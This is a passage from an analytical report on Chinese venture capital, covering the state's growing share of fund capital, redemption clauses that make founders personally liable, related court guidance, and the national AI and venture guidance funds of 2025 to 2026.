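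AI companies seem to have depended much less on foreign investors. In Tng and George's data, deals with foreign participation never made up more than about 10% of the value of Chinese AI deals between 2018 and 2021. The share fell to 3.7% in 2023 and recovered to 7.1% in 2025. These low figures are hard to reconcile with Gao's, and the two reports may define a foreign investor differently. If Tng and George's figures are even roughly right, the retreat of foreign investors explains less of the AI industry's reliance on the state than the fall from 54.8% suggests.

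Wang's second figure is the share of China's venture fundraising that came from dollar funds, which fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025. China Daily's *Dollar funds driving China VC charge* credits the 14% to Zero2IPO. This share depends on the currency in which a manager raises money. Dollar funds traditionally raised money from foreign institutions such as American pension funds and university endowments, but many of their managers were Chinese. When such a manager loses its American investors and raises its next fund in yuan, as ION Analytics reports has been happening, the dollar share falls even though the same people still choose the companies.

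Estimates of how little dollar money remained vary. ION Analytics cites less than $1 billion of commitments to dollar funds for China during part of 2025. Caixin's *China Private Equity Enters Consolidation Phase as Fundraising Crunch Persists* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain found about $4 billion for the full year. Bain's count covers private equity more widely, including funds that buy whole companies. Some venture managers had begun raising dollars again. China Daily lists a planned fund of at least $400 million from LightSpeed China Partners and another of at least $265 million from Monolith Management, which backs Moonshot AI.

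People quote the third figure most often as proof that the state has taken over. Wang writes that state-owned capital accounted for 82% of new contributions by limited partners in 2024. *中国私募股权市场出资人解读报告2025* (2025), by the data firm Zerone, China Merchants Bank and Cailian Press, reports that government bodies and state-controlled institutions supplied a higher share, 88.8%, of the capital that limited partners committed that year, up from 80.3% in 2020. The share had passed 90% by 2025, according to Chen's *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026).

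These high percentages are based on a wide definition of the state, which includes, for example, an investment arm of the state-owned bank ICBC that committed 52.7 billion yuan in 2024. A state-controlled bank has commercial as well as political reasons to invest. Zerone's figure is a little over half if we count only guidance funds, local state investment companies and the funds of funds they run. Wang's 82% is based on a definition between these two. Zerone's totals also exclude wealthy individuals because it counts only institutions.

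The state's share rose because its commitments fell more slowly than other investors' did. Limited partners committed about 2.07 trillion yuan in 2020 and 1.28 trillion in 2024. Zerone's percentages, applied to these totals, imply that state money fell by roughly a third, from about 1.66 trillion yuan to 1.13 trillion, while other money fell by roughly two-thirds, from about 410 billion to 140 billion. Up to 2024, the state had not filled the gap that private investors left.

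Guidance funds were an exception in 2024. Their commitments rose 44% to about 230 billion yuan, although the city of Beijing's fund alone accounted for 89 billion of that.

Independent fund managers had fewer sources of capital. Companies owned by the central government committed 133 billion yuan to outside funds in 2021 but less than 11 billion in 2024, because they increasingly set up and managed their own funds. Only 118 new fund managers registered in 2024, while 929 left the register.

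### Why investors turned to buybacks

In August 2023 China's securities regulator said it would limit new listings, hoping to support share prices by reducing the supply of shares. Mainland listings fell 30% that year, to 318, and the money they raised fell 40%, according to figures cited in Caixin's *China's PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024). In 2024 only 100 companies listed on the mainland, while another 119 Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong or the United States, according to Zerone data reported in Yang Wanyu's *江浙创投"溯流而上"* (2025).

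Chinese companies kept listing in the United States but raised far less money. In 2023, 37 companies raised $827 million, compared with $13.7 billion raised by 35 companies in 2020.

The Shanghai law firm Lifeng Partners estimated that funds would have trouble exiting about 130,000 investments in some 14,000 companies, according to Caixin's *China's Languishing IPO Market Strains Startup-Investor Relations* (2024). At the 2024 rate of 219 listings a year, listing all these companies would take more than sixty years. Many of them would never have qualified for a listing in any market, but their investors had often signed contracts on the assumption that they would.

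Those contracts contained redemption clauses. Chinese investors call these and similar agreements *dui du*, or "betting against each other", because the two sides bet on whether the company will meet a target. In an early case around 2002, the managers of the dairy company Mengniu made performance bets with Morgan Stanley and other foreign investors and won. When share prices were rising and listings were easy, investors rarely needed to use the redemption clauses.

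A buyback is a poor substitute for a listing. An investor who puts 50 million yuan into our robot maker at 8% simple interest earns 4 million yuan a year, so after five years it can claim 70 million, or 1.4 times its money. Yang reports that by the end of the first day's trading, the average stake in a company that listed in Hong Kong in 2024 was worth 4.41 times its cost. A claim that pays at most 1.4 times its cost cannot make up for a fund's many failures, so investors turn to buybacks when they no longer expect a success.

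Some investors could still sell their stakes. Bain puts the value of private equity exits in Greater China at about $17 billion in 2023, $46 billion in 2024 and $53 billion in 2025. These totals include sales of large, mature businesses, which are of little help to a venture fund with a small stake in an unprofitable start-up.

### The advantage of claiming first

Suppose three investors each put 50 million yuan into the robot maker on the same terms. After five years without a listing, each can claim 70 million yuan, or 210 million in total, but the company has only 80 million in cash. The first investor to collect gets its full 70 million, and the other two divide the remaining 10 million. If all three claim together and share the cash equally, each gets about 27 million.

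This can destroy a company that is worth keeping. Suppose that if all three investors wait, the robot maker has an even chance of listing, which would make each stake worth 150 million yuan, and an even chance of failing completely. Waiting is then worth 75 million yuan on average to each investor, more than the 70 million it could claim, so all three do best if they all wait. But an investor who waits while another collects will probably end up with 5 million, so each has to claim as soon as it doubts that the others will wait. Depositors face the same problem in a bank run.

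Caixin reports that in practice, when one investor demands a buyback, others often follow because they fear being left with shares that nobody will buy, and the company can collapse. In the 2025 deals that Han Kun (2026) advised on, about a third of redemption clauses allowed an investor to demand its money as soon as any other investor did. This protects investors from being last to claim, but a single impatient investor can set off claims from all the others.

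When a company has raised several rounds, each round's deadline usually runs from the day that round closed, so the earliest investors can claim first. Later investors sometimes ask earlier ones to postpone their deadlines as a condition of investing. All the earlier investors agreed in about 41% of Han Kun's deals with the automatic provision, and none agreed in about a third.

### How the founder becomes liable

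Wang writes that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain a redemption clause, and that roughly two-thirds of the time the founder is personally liable. Han Kun's figures are similar. The clause appeared in 79.72% of its 2025 deals, and the company alone was liable in only 16.57% of those. The founder could have to pay in about 81% of deals with a clause, or about 65% of all deals, leaving out a few unusual arrangements. In some of these deals, the founder is liable only in certain circumstances or after the company has failed to pay. All these percentages come from the clients of one large law firm, and smaller deals without expensive lawyers may differ.

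Founders are involved in buyback demands because Chinese law makes it hard to collect from the company. Law professor Kailiang Ma explains why in ECGI's *Redemption Rights in Chinese VC Deals* (2026). Paying out capital to shareholders could leave nothing for creditors, so a company must reduce its registered capital before it buys back shares. To do that, it must notify creditors and win a shareholder vote, which now often has to be unanimous. The founder is usually a shareholder and has a strong reason to vote against a payment that could close the company.

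The courts once went further and treated buyback agreements with the company itself as invalid. In 2019 the Supreme People's Court accepted them in principle, but kept the requirement to protect creditors. Zhang Baohua (2021), in *对赌协议下股份回购义务可履行性的判定*, argues that the company should not have to complete a capital reduction before it pays. Instead, the court should ask whether the company has money it can pay without harming creditors, and could order it to pay in part or in instalments. Under that approach, our three investors might each recover something over several years while the robot maker stayed open.

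Investors ask founders to promise personally to buy back shares because a founder's promise does not require a capital reduction. A company that raises money through an offshore entity, typically in the Cayman Islands, can buy back shares more easily. In Han Kun's data, the company is the only party liable in 34% of buyback clauses in offshore deals, compared with 10% where investors buy shares directly in a Chinese company.

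Many founders negotiate a limit on what they owe, often the value of their own shares. If the company has failed by the time the investor demands payment, those shares may be worth almost nothing, so the founder can keep the family home. Without a limit, the founder in our example may still owe the full 70 million yuan.

A founder's spouse can be held liable for the debt after the founder dies. The film company Galloping Horse missed its deadline to list by the end of 2013, and its founder, Li Ming, died soon afterwards. *Wave of Litigation Exits in the Primary Market* (Yue, 2024) reports that an investor belonging to the China Construction Bank group sued Li's widow, Jin Yan, in 2016. The courts ruled that the obligation was a joint marital debt and held her liable.

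Such claims became common after listings became scarce. Chen and Gao (2025), in *Venture Capital 2025*, report that more than 90% of redemption cases involve both the company and its founder. Courts may freeze founders' assets, restrict their travel and put those who do not pay on a national debtor blacklist. TechCabal's *A founder's personal assets as collateral for failure* (2025) lists limits on booking hotels and using high-speed trains among the consequences. China has no national personal bankruptcy law that would let a founder clear the debt and start again.

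One founder told the Financial Times that his investors had promised verbally never to enforce the clause, and that this had been true in 2017 and 2018 (quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese Venture Capitalists Force Failed Founders On To Debtor Blacklist*). The investors may have meant it, since they still expected to sell their shares at that time.

### State funds in court

Shenzhen Capital Group, which the Shenzhen city government founded with commercial shareholders in 1999, is one of China's leading venture investors. Like other state-owned bodies, it advertises for outside lawyers on a public procurement site, which made its lawsuits visible. Yue counted 41 litigation tenders since the start of 2023, 35 of them over buybacks, mostly because companies had missed a listing deadline. In one case, the group had invested 200 million yuan in 2019 on condition that the company list within four years.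 The site hid the tenders after they attracted public attention.

The tenders show that the group, a large state fund with a national mission to support technology, behaved much like a private creditor when its deadlines passed. But 35 lawsuits are few compared with its 1,825 investments.

Investors who sue rarely get their money back. Lifeng Partners studied hundreds of court decisions and found that judges sided with the investor in more than four-fifths of them. Only 4.62% of the cases that reached enforcement ended with the investor fully repaid, according to Caixin. People in the industry estimated that fewer than one company in five could meet its obligations after losing in court.

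Managers still have a reason to sue, because they answer to their own limited partners and would have to explain letting a 70 million yuan claim expire. Winning a judgment at least shows that they tried, even if they collect nothing. State funds face more pressure because they have to preserve public assets. An official who forgives the debt may be accused of giving those assets away, even if forgiving it would have saved the company and produced a larger return later.

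This supports part of Wang's explanation of why state money meant for the long term reaches companies with short-term demands attached, but the state is only part of the cause. Redemption clauses were already in nearly all deals during the boom years, when private and dollar funds were much stronger. Investors began enforcing them widely after the regulator restricted listings. State limited partners probably made it harder for managers to wait, but private managers whose funds were expiring also had reasons not to wait.

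Han Kun's data don't show how much state investors add to buyback demands. State-linked investors joined more than half of the firm's onshore deals in 2025, and nearly 40% of all its deals. Redemption clauses appear in 87% of onshore deals and 66% of offshore ones, and onshore deals also make founders liable more often. But the capital reduction rule would produce these differences even if state and private investors wanted the same terms.

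### The six-month window

On 29 August 2024 the Supreme People's Court published an answer to a judge's question about how long an investor may wait before demanding a buyback. As Zhang Yaxing and Liu Kun (2024) explain in *焦点热议*, if the contract sets a period, that period applies. If it doesn't, the investor has to make the demand within a reasonable time, which should normally be no more than six months. The ordinary time limit for lawsuits begins once the investor makes the demand, so the investor does not also have to sue within six months. Wang describes the answer more broadly, as requiring investors to use the right within six months of the missed target.

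The court wanted to give founders some certainty about whether they would have to buy back an investor's shares. Without a time limit, an investor could wait for years to see whether the company recovered, then keep its shares if it did or demand its money back with more interest if it did not.

A limit also forces investors to decide sooner. Wang Lida and Cai Wei, of the law firm Guantao, write in *最高院股权回购行权期限答疑意见解读与应对* that investors often prefer to find a buyer for their shares or help the company improve, which usually takes longer than six months. An investor willing to wait might now have to file a claim just to keep the right to a buyback. In our example, that claim could start the rush for the company's 80 million yuan. The two lawyers also stress that the court's answer was guidance for judges, not a binding interpretation of the law. The answer came a year after listings had tightened,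 so it cannot have caused the first wave of lawsuits, though it may have added to the claims that followed.

In September 2025 the court published a draft interpretation of the Company Law that would change the incentive. *权利之界，行权之限* (Gu Jia, He Chunyan and colleagues, 2025) explains that, if a contract set no period, the founder or other shareholder who owes the buyback would first ask the investor to choose. The investor would then have a reasonable time to answer, which the draft does not define in months. An investor could therefore stay silent until asked without losing its claim.

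The same lawyers had just settled a dispute over more than 200 million yuan in which the investor had waited two and a half years before making a claim. The company bought the investor's shares and used them for an employee share scheme, which freed the founder from the debt. This required the company to have money and every shareholder to agree, so a similar settlement is unlikely to help most failed start-ups.

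### The case for the clauses, and attempts at reform

Investors defend redemption clauses as a way to make deals that would otherwise fail. A founder knows more about the company than investors do, and may exaggerate its chances of listing. A founder who predicts a listing within five years, and agrees to owe money if it doesn't happen, gives the investor some reason to believe the prediction. The clause also gives the founder a reason to work towards a listing, and lets an investor accept a valuation that it would reject as too high without the clause.

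Buyback clauses bear on whether the boom is a bubble because they can raise valuations without any improvement in the company. An investor who expects to recover its money with interest has less reason to argue about the price. Yue reports that many investors came to care more about securing buyback rights than about examining the business. Wang Shu, the legal director of an investment firm, compared their reliance on the clauses to heroin addiction. But few investors collect in full, so the clauses protect them much less than they appear to.

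Critics also object to who bears the risk. Zhang Wei, a law professor in Singapore, questioned in Caixin why a struggling founder should have to compensate investors when the company has grown. With a redemption clause, the investor keeps the chance of a large gain while trying to pass any loss to the founder. The founder may respond by choosing safer projects or rushing to list before the company is ready.

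Lawyers disagree about what should replace the present rules. The court's 2025 draft would keep buyback agreements with unlisted companies valid but reject certain similar agreements with listed companies (Liu Jing and Gao Xiya, *回购更难、责任更重？*, 2025). Liu Junhai criticizes the draft in *论投资风险对赌条款效力的二元论裁判思维* (2026). He would invalidate the company's own obligation under these agreements to protect its creditors and small shareholders. He would still allow agreements with the people who control a company, but limit what they could owe. Ma would let a company pay whenever it remained solvent, without the full capital reduction procedure, as American companies can.

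Investors could also protect themselves without a buyback by paying in stages, as Wang Wenyu (2026) recommends in *對賭協議的缺失與改善*. Instead of giving the robot maker 50 million yuan at once, an investor might pay 20 million now and 30 million when the first robot works. If the robot never works, the investor loses 20 million and the founder owes nothing. The investor has to keep checking the company's progress, whereas under a redemption clause they only have to check whether a deadline has passed.

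By February 2026 the industry was under pressure to use buyback clauses in a "reasonable" manner (Caixin, *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying*, 2026), and guidance was moving towards more flexible exits. The share of Han Kun's deals with a redemption clause had already fallen from 91.5% in 2023 to below 80% in 2025, and the average simple interest rate was 8.03%, down from 9.73% in 2017. Of the clauses with a listing deadline, 41% now allowed more than five years.

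Han Kun attributes the decline in buyback clauses partly to founders who had read about the lawsuits and refused to sign. The decline also reflects a larger share of early-stage deals and of companies based in the United States, where such clauses are less common, so it may overstate how much more lenient Chinese investors became. Investors who still obtained a clause were more likely than before to make the founder share the obligation.

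## New national funds and the promise of patient money, 2025 to early 2026

Chinese officials use the term patient capital (*nai xin zi ben*) for the money that start-ups lacked, which can wait many years for a return and tolerate failed projects. Wang traces the term's rise to April 2024, when the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, called for more patient capital to finance new technology. In June the State Council followed with 17 measures on venture capital. According to a summary by Zhengzhou Municipal Government, officials said at the press briefing that state companies' capital and government funds should become patient capital first and set an example for the rest of the market. They also wanted insurers, which can wait longer than most investors, to put more into venture funds.

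He Jie, a member of China's national political advisory body, said in Yang Wanyu's *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金* (2025) that the existing funds overlapped heavily and attracted too little outside money. Zhang Chi adds in *新规破解科创投资痛点* (2026), a note for the rating agency China Lianhe, that the funds focused too much on short-term financial returns and tolerated too little risk.

### The January 2025 guidance

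On 7 January 2025, the General Office of the State Council (2025) published China's first national guidelines for government investment funds. Some of the 25 points are prohibitions, but many only encourage local governments to act, including most of those on patient investment.

The firmest change is that officials should no longer judge a fund simply by the profit or loss of one project or one year, so one large success can make up for several failures. The State Council also encouraged governments to exempt managers from blame for a failed investment if they had followed the rules and examined the company properly.

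More tolerance also means less scrutiny, which is a drawback in an industry where the Big Fund's leaders came under investigation for corruption. A manager who has ten years to show results can collect fees for ten years before anyone knows whether the investments were any good. The guidance partly addresses this by basing fees on money that investors have paid in or that the fund has invested, so a manager would earn nothing extra from money that was promised but never paid.

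The State Council told governments not to set up funds for the purpose of attracting investment to their area, but it only encouraged them to reduce or abolish the local reinvestment requirements that make funds lure companies. A city could therefore announce a fund for innovation, in line with the guidance, and still require the manager to invest a fixed amount locally.

Under the guidance, governments may also give venture capital funds longer terms, longer assessment periods and a larger share of public money, though it sets no minimum term. These allowances do not cover what it calls industry investment funds, which build up supply chains. Governments should set requirements for those funds that suit the industry. A city may need as much patience to finance a robot factory as to finance a laboratory, but the guidance leaves that for the city to decide.

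Finally, the State Council wanted fewer layers between governments and companies. Under its guidance, sub-funds, which get their money from a larger fund, should normally buy shares in companies rather than pass the money to another fund. But the guidance also encourages venture capital funds to invest through sub-funds, so at least one extra manager usually remains.

### The national AI fund

Later that month, the industry and finance ministries set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Wang notes that it came days after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. A fund of that size takes longer than a few days to arrange, so the ministries had probably planned it before then, though years of earlier export controls may well have influenced their decision.

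The fund invests in young companies along the AI supply chain, from computing power and data to robots and self-driving vehicles. Guozhi Investment, a state-backed firm in Shanghai, manages the fund. Part of its money comes from the third phase of the Big Fund, so adding the two funds' totals counts some money twice.

Wang doesn't name any of the companies the fund has bought into. The fund is evidence that the central government wanted to finance AI start-ups, but without a list of investments and prices, we can't tell from it whether the state's money was patient or whether it pushed up valuations.

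### The national venture capital guidance fund

Beijing has published much more about its other new fund, the national venture capital guidance fund. Officials promised it at a news conference in March 2025, according to China Daily's *Fresh measures set to help create new growth drivers* (2025), and it began operating on 26 December. The finance ministry supplied 100 billion yuan ($14 billion). It raised the money by selling ultra-long special government bonds, according to Bloomberg's *China starts state-backed venture funds to support tech startups*, so it does not need the start-ups to repay it soon.

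The fund has three tiers. A national company holds the 100 billion yuan and invests in three regional funds, which cover the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Shenzhen. The regional funds invest in sub-funds, typically run by private venture firms, and directly in some companies.

Each regional fund should eventually exceed 50 billion yuan, according to Bloomberg and China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green light* (2025). *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) gives 50 billion as the total for all three. The per-fund figure is more likely to be right, because Wang reports that the three registered with roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each.

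State-backed firms manage all three regional funds. CICC Capital, part of the investment bank CICC, runs the Beijing-area fund, and a subsidiary of the state-owned investment group SDIC runs the Shanghai-area fund. Shenzhen Capital Group, the state investor whose public tenders revealed its buyback lawsuits, runs the Greater Bay Area fund.

Under the fund's rules, at least 70% of investments should go to seed-stage and other early-stage firms. Bloomberg reports that the fund will look for companies valued at no more than 500 million yuan and invest at most 50 million yuan in each deal. Sub-funds should average no more than 1 billion yuan, so a sub-fund of that size would need at least 20 deals to invest all its money.

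These limits keep the fund out of the most expensive deals of the boom. DeepSeek's 2026 round was more than a thousand times the fund's maximum for a single deal. The fund can still affect prices indirectly, because every company it helps to start will need larger investors later. Guo Fangming, a finance ministry official, described the plan as a relay that prepares good projects for later stages (Zhu, 2025, *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*).

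The central government has supplied a tenth of the trillion yuan that reports often attribute to the fund, and officials hope others will add the rest. They want more than 600 sub-funds, but 600 averaging 1 billion yuan each would hold only 600 billion. To reach a trillion at that average size, the fund would need many more sub-funds, or officials would have to count other money, such as what outside investors put into the same companies.

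The fund would need to raise 900 billion yuan from other investors over its ten-year investment period, or an average of 90 billion a year. In 2024, China's non-state limited partners committed only about 140 billion yuan to funds of all kinds. Private investors are unlikely to put two-thirds of that amount into one government programme each year, so much of the money will probably come from cities, state-owned companies and state banks, which officials also invited to take part.

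At the launch, the regional funds signed agreements with 49 sub-funds and 27 companies or projects, in fields such as chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces and aerospace. Ouyang notes that these were statements of intent, although Huo Fupeng, the fund's chairman, expected some investments to follow soon. In August 2026 Wang counted more than 25 deals since the launch. She may be counting the 27 original agreements, since the numbers are close.

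### How twenty years becomes five

The national fund will last for 20 years, with ten for investing and ten for getting the money back. Shanghai's 10 billion yuan fund for future industries has a 15-year term and no outside investors, according to China Daily's *Shanghai fund to start selecting sub-funds soon* (2025). RIETI's *China in Transition* gives 10 to 20 years as the usual range for government funds. Wang argues that by the time money from such long-term funds reaches a company, it often comes with a demand for returns within three to five years.

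To return to our robot maker, suppose that in 2027 the Yangtze River Delta's regional fund commits 200 million yuan to a new sub-fund of 1 billion. A regional fund may not be a sub-fund's largest investor, so the manager needs another investor to put in more. A city that wants a robot industry offers 300 million, and state companies and private investors supply the rest.

The sub-fund has a term of ten years. *番禺区战略性新兴产业创业投资引导基金2024年度申报指南* (2024) gives this as the normal maximum for sub-funds in Panyu, a district of Guangzhou, but the national fund's sub-funds may have longer or shorter terms. In 2029 the manager invests 50 million yuan in the robot maker, with a redemption clause that makes the founder liable if the company has not listed within five years.

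| Date | What happens | Years since the company got its money |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The national fund opens | |
| 2027 | The sub-fund opens | |
| 2029 | The sub-fund invests in the robot maker | 0 |
| 2032 | The city official who backed the deal is due to move | 3 |
| 2034 | The founder's deadline for a listing passes | 5 |
| 2037 | The sub-fund expires | 8 |
| 2045 | The national fund expires | 16 |

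The national fund could wait 16 years for the robot maker to succeed, but the founder has only five years. If the company hasn't listed by 2034, the sub-fund can demand its money back with interest. Unless the contract says otherwise, the sub-fund will normally have only six months to make that demand.

The manager sets the deadline three years before the sub-fund expires to leave time for the lock-up and the sale of the shares, or for a court case if the company fails to list. With that margin, a company that gets its money in 2031 has only three years to list. A ten-year sub-fund can therefore produce deadlines in Wang's range of three to five years even if everyone involved behaves sensibly.

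The city official wants visible progress by 2032. This doesn't force an exit, but it could lead the robot maker to open a factory before its robots are ready to sell. The company would then have less money to improve them and would find it harder to meet the 2034 deadline.

Eight of the eleven years are lost because the sub-fund expires before the national fund. The same would happen with an ordinary American venture fund, because a ten-year fund cannot hold a stake for 16 years without an extension. The early buyback deadline and the official's timetable are more particular to China.

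The national fund's 20-year term seems designed to accommodate ten years of new sub-funds, each lasting ten years. If the fund keeps backing new ones until its investment period ends in 2035, the last will expire in 2045, when the national fund does. It would need the full 20 years even if no company ever got more than ten. The long term gives fund managers a steady source of money, which they badly needed after 2021, but it helps much less with the needs of a founder who takes 15 years to build a robot.

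Wang bases her account largely on interviews with investors, start-up employees and others during a few weeks in China, and she gives no data on how long state-backed funds hold their shares. Exits from Chinese AI companies now typically take nearly ten years, so the figure of three to five years is better read as how soon investors demand an exit than as how long they wait for one.

### What the new rules leave in place

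Some local governments have lengthened their sub-funds' terms since 2025. Xiamen's city government (2025) raised the limit to 12 years for sub-funds of its 5 billion yuan science and technology fund. Shenzhen's guide for managers of its new-energy fund also allows 12 years, including any extension. A 12-year term would move the expiry of the sub-fund in our example from 2037 to 2039. The manager could then give the robot maker until 2036 to list, but is not required to, and may prefer to keep the earlier deadline and have two more years to sell.

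Direct investment by the regional funds would help more, because a regional fund that owns a company's shares directly does not have to sell them when a sub-fund expires. The 27 projects at the launch were direct investments, but such deals leave out the private manager whose judgment the government wanted. The 17 measures of 2024 included another remedy, a trial that lets funds hand shares to their investors instead of selling them. The regional fund could then keep its part of a successful robot maker after 2037. This works best for listed shares, so it does little for a company that has just missed its listing deadline.

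State-backed funds can also give companies more time by buying stakes from expiring funds. Chambers' *Alternative Funds 2025* (2025) reports that government funds increasingly finance such buyers, and the State Council's guidance supports these buyers too. If one bought the sub-fund's stake in 2034, the manager would get its cash and the robot maker could carry on. But the new owner would probably ask for a new deadline, and the two funds would have to agree on a price that no outside buyer had tested.

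None of the new rules restricts redemption clauses. The closest provision is in the *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法* (2026), trial measures that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, issued with three ministries on 12 January 2026. It bans government funds from disguising loans as share purchases in ways that add to local governments' hidden debts. A buyback with 8% interest resembles a loan, but the founder owes the money, so the ban does not seem to cover it. The regional fund also cannot easily insist on gentler terms, because it is never the sub-fund's largest investor.

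That rule was meant to leave room for the market, but it weakens another of the national fund's better features. Zhitongcaijing (2025) reports that Bai Jingyu, an NDRC official, said the national fund would not require local reinvestment. But the city that supplies 300 million yuan to our sub-fund has made no such promise, so the robot maker may still have to build its factory there.

Cities were still asking for this after the January 2025 guidance. In July 2025, Ma'anshan, in Anhui province, published a guide for managers of its AI-focused fund. The city required sub-funds to invest at least 1.2 times the city fund's contribution in companies registered in one district. A company from elsewhere could count towards the total if it moved there and promised to stay for five years. The city openly stated in the guide that such arrangements should help the fund attract businesses and talent.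 The State Council had told governments not to set up funds for a very similar purpose. Xiamen took a softer approach and made the number of projects that settle locally one factor in whether a manager gets more public money.

Local governments have gone further in accepting losses. The Fujian Department of Finance's *关于省十四届人大四次会议第20261635号建议的答复* (2026) describes a 2 billion yuan provincial fund that invests in specialised small companies and may test a loss tolerance of 50%. The province also exempts honest and careful managers from blame for a failed investment if it fit the fund's purpose and strategy, was in a national fund or one of its sub-funds, or followed a national fund or a good manager into a company.

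The third condition makes it safe for managers to copy the national funds. Suppose a Fujian manager can choose between an unknown local company and a robot maker that a national fund has just backed. If the local company fails, the manager has to argue that it suited the Fujian fund's strategy, whereas if the robot maker fails, it is enough to point to the national fund's investment. Many managers will reasonably choose the robot maker, and an earlier investor who expects this can pay a higher price for its shares. A rule meant to encourage state funds to take more risk could therefore feed a bubble.

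The NDRC's measures of January 2026 are meant to stop funds from crowding into the same industries. Governments should assess projects carefully even in favoured industries, so that funds do not follow trends blindly or duplicate each other's factories. Each province must draw up a detailed list of the industries its funds should focus on, and may normally change it only once a year. Where a region has many similar funds, they should adjust, merge or close in an orderly way when their terms end. Liu Guoyan, a researcher at a government-affiliated academy, expects the rules to direct more money to risky, long-term fields that private investors have neglected (Ouyang and Zhang 2026, *Govt funds for investment in reform focus*).

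On the same day, however, the NDRC published a scoring system that may have the opposite effect. Evaluators will grade each fund on 13 indicators in three groups, with 60% of the score based on the group that measures how well the fund follows policy. *四部门重磅发文，政府投资基金力挺新质生产力* (环球网, 2026) lists humanoid robots and generative AI among the fields that count as supporting new industry. Private investors were already funding both by 2026. A province with no particular strength in robots might leave them off its own list, but its funds would then give up one of the easier ways to score well. Managers have reason to care about the evaluations because they will also affect a fund's official credit record.

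In June 2026 the State Council tightened the rules again with Document No. 54, which covers private investment funds in general. Wang Jinghua (2026), in *从扩规模到提质量*, a note for the rating agency Dagong, explains that counties and urban districts may in principle no longer set up government funds, and that governments should merge weak or overlapping ones. The restriction on counties and districts should reduce duplication more reliably than advice against blindly following trends, because the smallest governments have the fewest promising companies to choose from.

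The document also requires local financial officials and securities regulators to assess a fund before it can register as a business. No new private equity or venture capital manager won approval that June, the first such month in 12 years, according to China Money Network's *China’s Venture Ecosystem Faces Transformation Amid Stricter Regulations and State Capital Influence* (2026). This may only be because officials were still working out the new procedure. But if approvals stay rare, the national fund will have to find managers for its 600 sub-funds among existing firms. Yue (2026), in *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem*, expects wealthy state funds to dominate what remains of the industry. Managers of those funds risk the most by forgiving a founder's debt to the state.

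## The funding boom of 2026: how much, from whom and at what prices

Chinese venture and private equity funds raised 1.05 trillion yuan ($156 billion) in the first half of 2026, almost 50% more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global (2026). They invested 565.4 billion yuan, up 32%, and nearly 68% of it went into information technology, chips and biotechnology. Limited partners had committed only 1.28 trillion yuan in all of 2024, by Zerone's count.

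### Counting the money

Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) between January and June 2026, according to the Chinese start-up database ITjuzi. Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) reports this total without defining the AI sector, so it may include companies that make chips, robots or cars. DeepSeek's round of more than 50 billion yuan made up about a sixth of the total.

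PitchBook's count is far lower. Tng and George find $9.1 billion of venture deals in Chinese AI between 1 January and 12 April, or about 61 billion yuan. At the same pace, the total would have reached about 110 billion yuan by the end of June. Adding DeepSeek's 2026 round, which is not on their list of large deals, would raise that to about 160 billion yuan, still little more than half of ITjuzi's figure. The rest of the gap is presumably because the two firms define AI and venture deals differently.

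The two counts agree much more closely on the trend, with both showing a rise in 2026. ITjuzi counted more investment in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and PitchBook's total for the first 15 weeks was 87% of the $10.5 billion it recorded for all of 2025. AI's share of all Chinese venture investment by value rose from 19.6% in 2025 to 38.1% in early 2026.

*China's 'future industries' push triggers flood of venture capital, bubble concerns* (Hall, Shen and Wu, 2026) cites the data firm ChinaVenture, which counted $91.6 billion of venture and private equity investment across all industries from January to May, up nearly 60%. That is about 620 billion yuan, more than Caixin Global reports for six months, so the two totals cannot cover the same deals. Private equity includes purchases of large stakes in mature businesses, and one count may include more of these than the other.

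| Count | Period in 2026 | Amount | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITjuzi, in Yicai Global | January to June | Over 300 billion yuan | AI |
| Tng and George | 1 January to 12 April | $9.1 billion (about 61 billion yuan) | Venture deals in AI |
| Caixin Global | January to June | 565.4 billion yuan | Venture and private equity, all industries |
| ChinaVenture, in Hall and colleagues | January to May | $91.6 billion (about 620 billion yuan) | Venture and private equity, all industries |

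Some published figures are wrong. In August 2025 the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost reported that Chinese AI companies had raised 597 billion yuan in the first half of that year. According to a note to the English translation, TMTPost's source, a report by the data firm CB Insights, gave only $1.9 billion. Anyone who compared the 2026 total with the 597 billion yuan would wrongly conclude that AI funding had halved.

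Much of the increase came from a few very large rounds. In PitchBook's data, the average AI deal more than quadrupled, from $46.9 million in 2025 to $199 million in early 2026. The median deal, which better reflects a typical start-up, recovered only modestly, from $5.6 million to $7.4 million. Four companies raised about 45% of the money: Rokid, which makes smart glasses ($2 billion), the biotechnology platform Earendil Labs ($787 million), and the model developers Moonshot AI ($700 million) and StepFun ($567 million).

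### How much of the money is the state's

The state's share of funding depends on where in the chain of investors we measure it. Suppose cities and state companies supply 800 million yuan of a 1 billion yuan fund that has a private manager. The fund puts 100 million into a 500 million yuan round for our robot maker, and Tencent supplies the other 400 million. The state provided 80% of the fund's money but manages none of it. Through the fund, it also provided 80 million yuan of the round, or 16%, but a database that lists only direct investors may show no government involvement.

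The state's share is highest among the investors who put money into funds. Chen reports that state investors, using Zerone's wide definition of the state, accounted for more than 90% of the capital committed to funds in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021.

State-backed managers control a smaller share, about 70%. Caixin Global, citing Zero2IPO, reports that just over a third of fund managers had state backing in mid-2026 and that they managed 71% of the market's capital. On average, a state-backed manager ran more than four times as much money as a private one. Kwan, in *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital*, gives about 70% for the end of 2025, also from Zero2IPO, so the state's share changed little in the first six months of 2026. But that share covers funds raised over many years, so it would change slowly even if new money came from very different investors.

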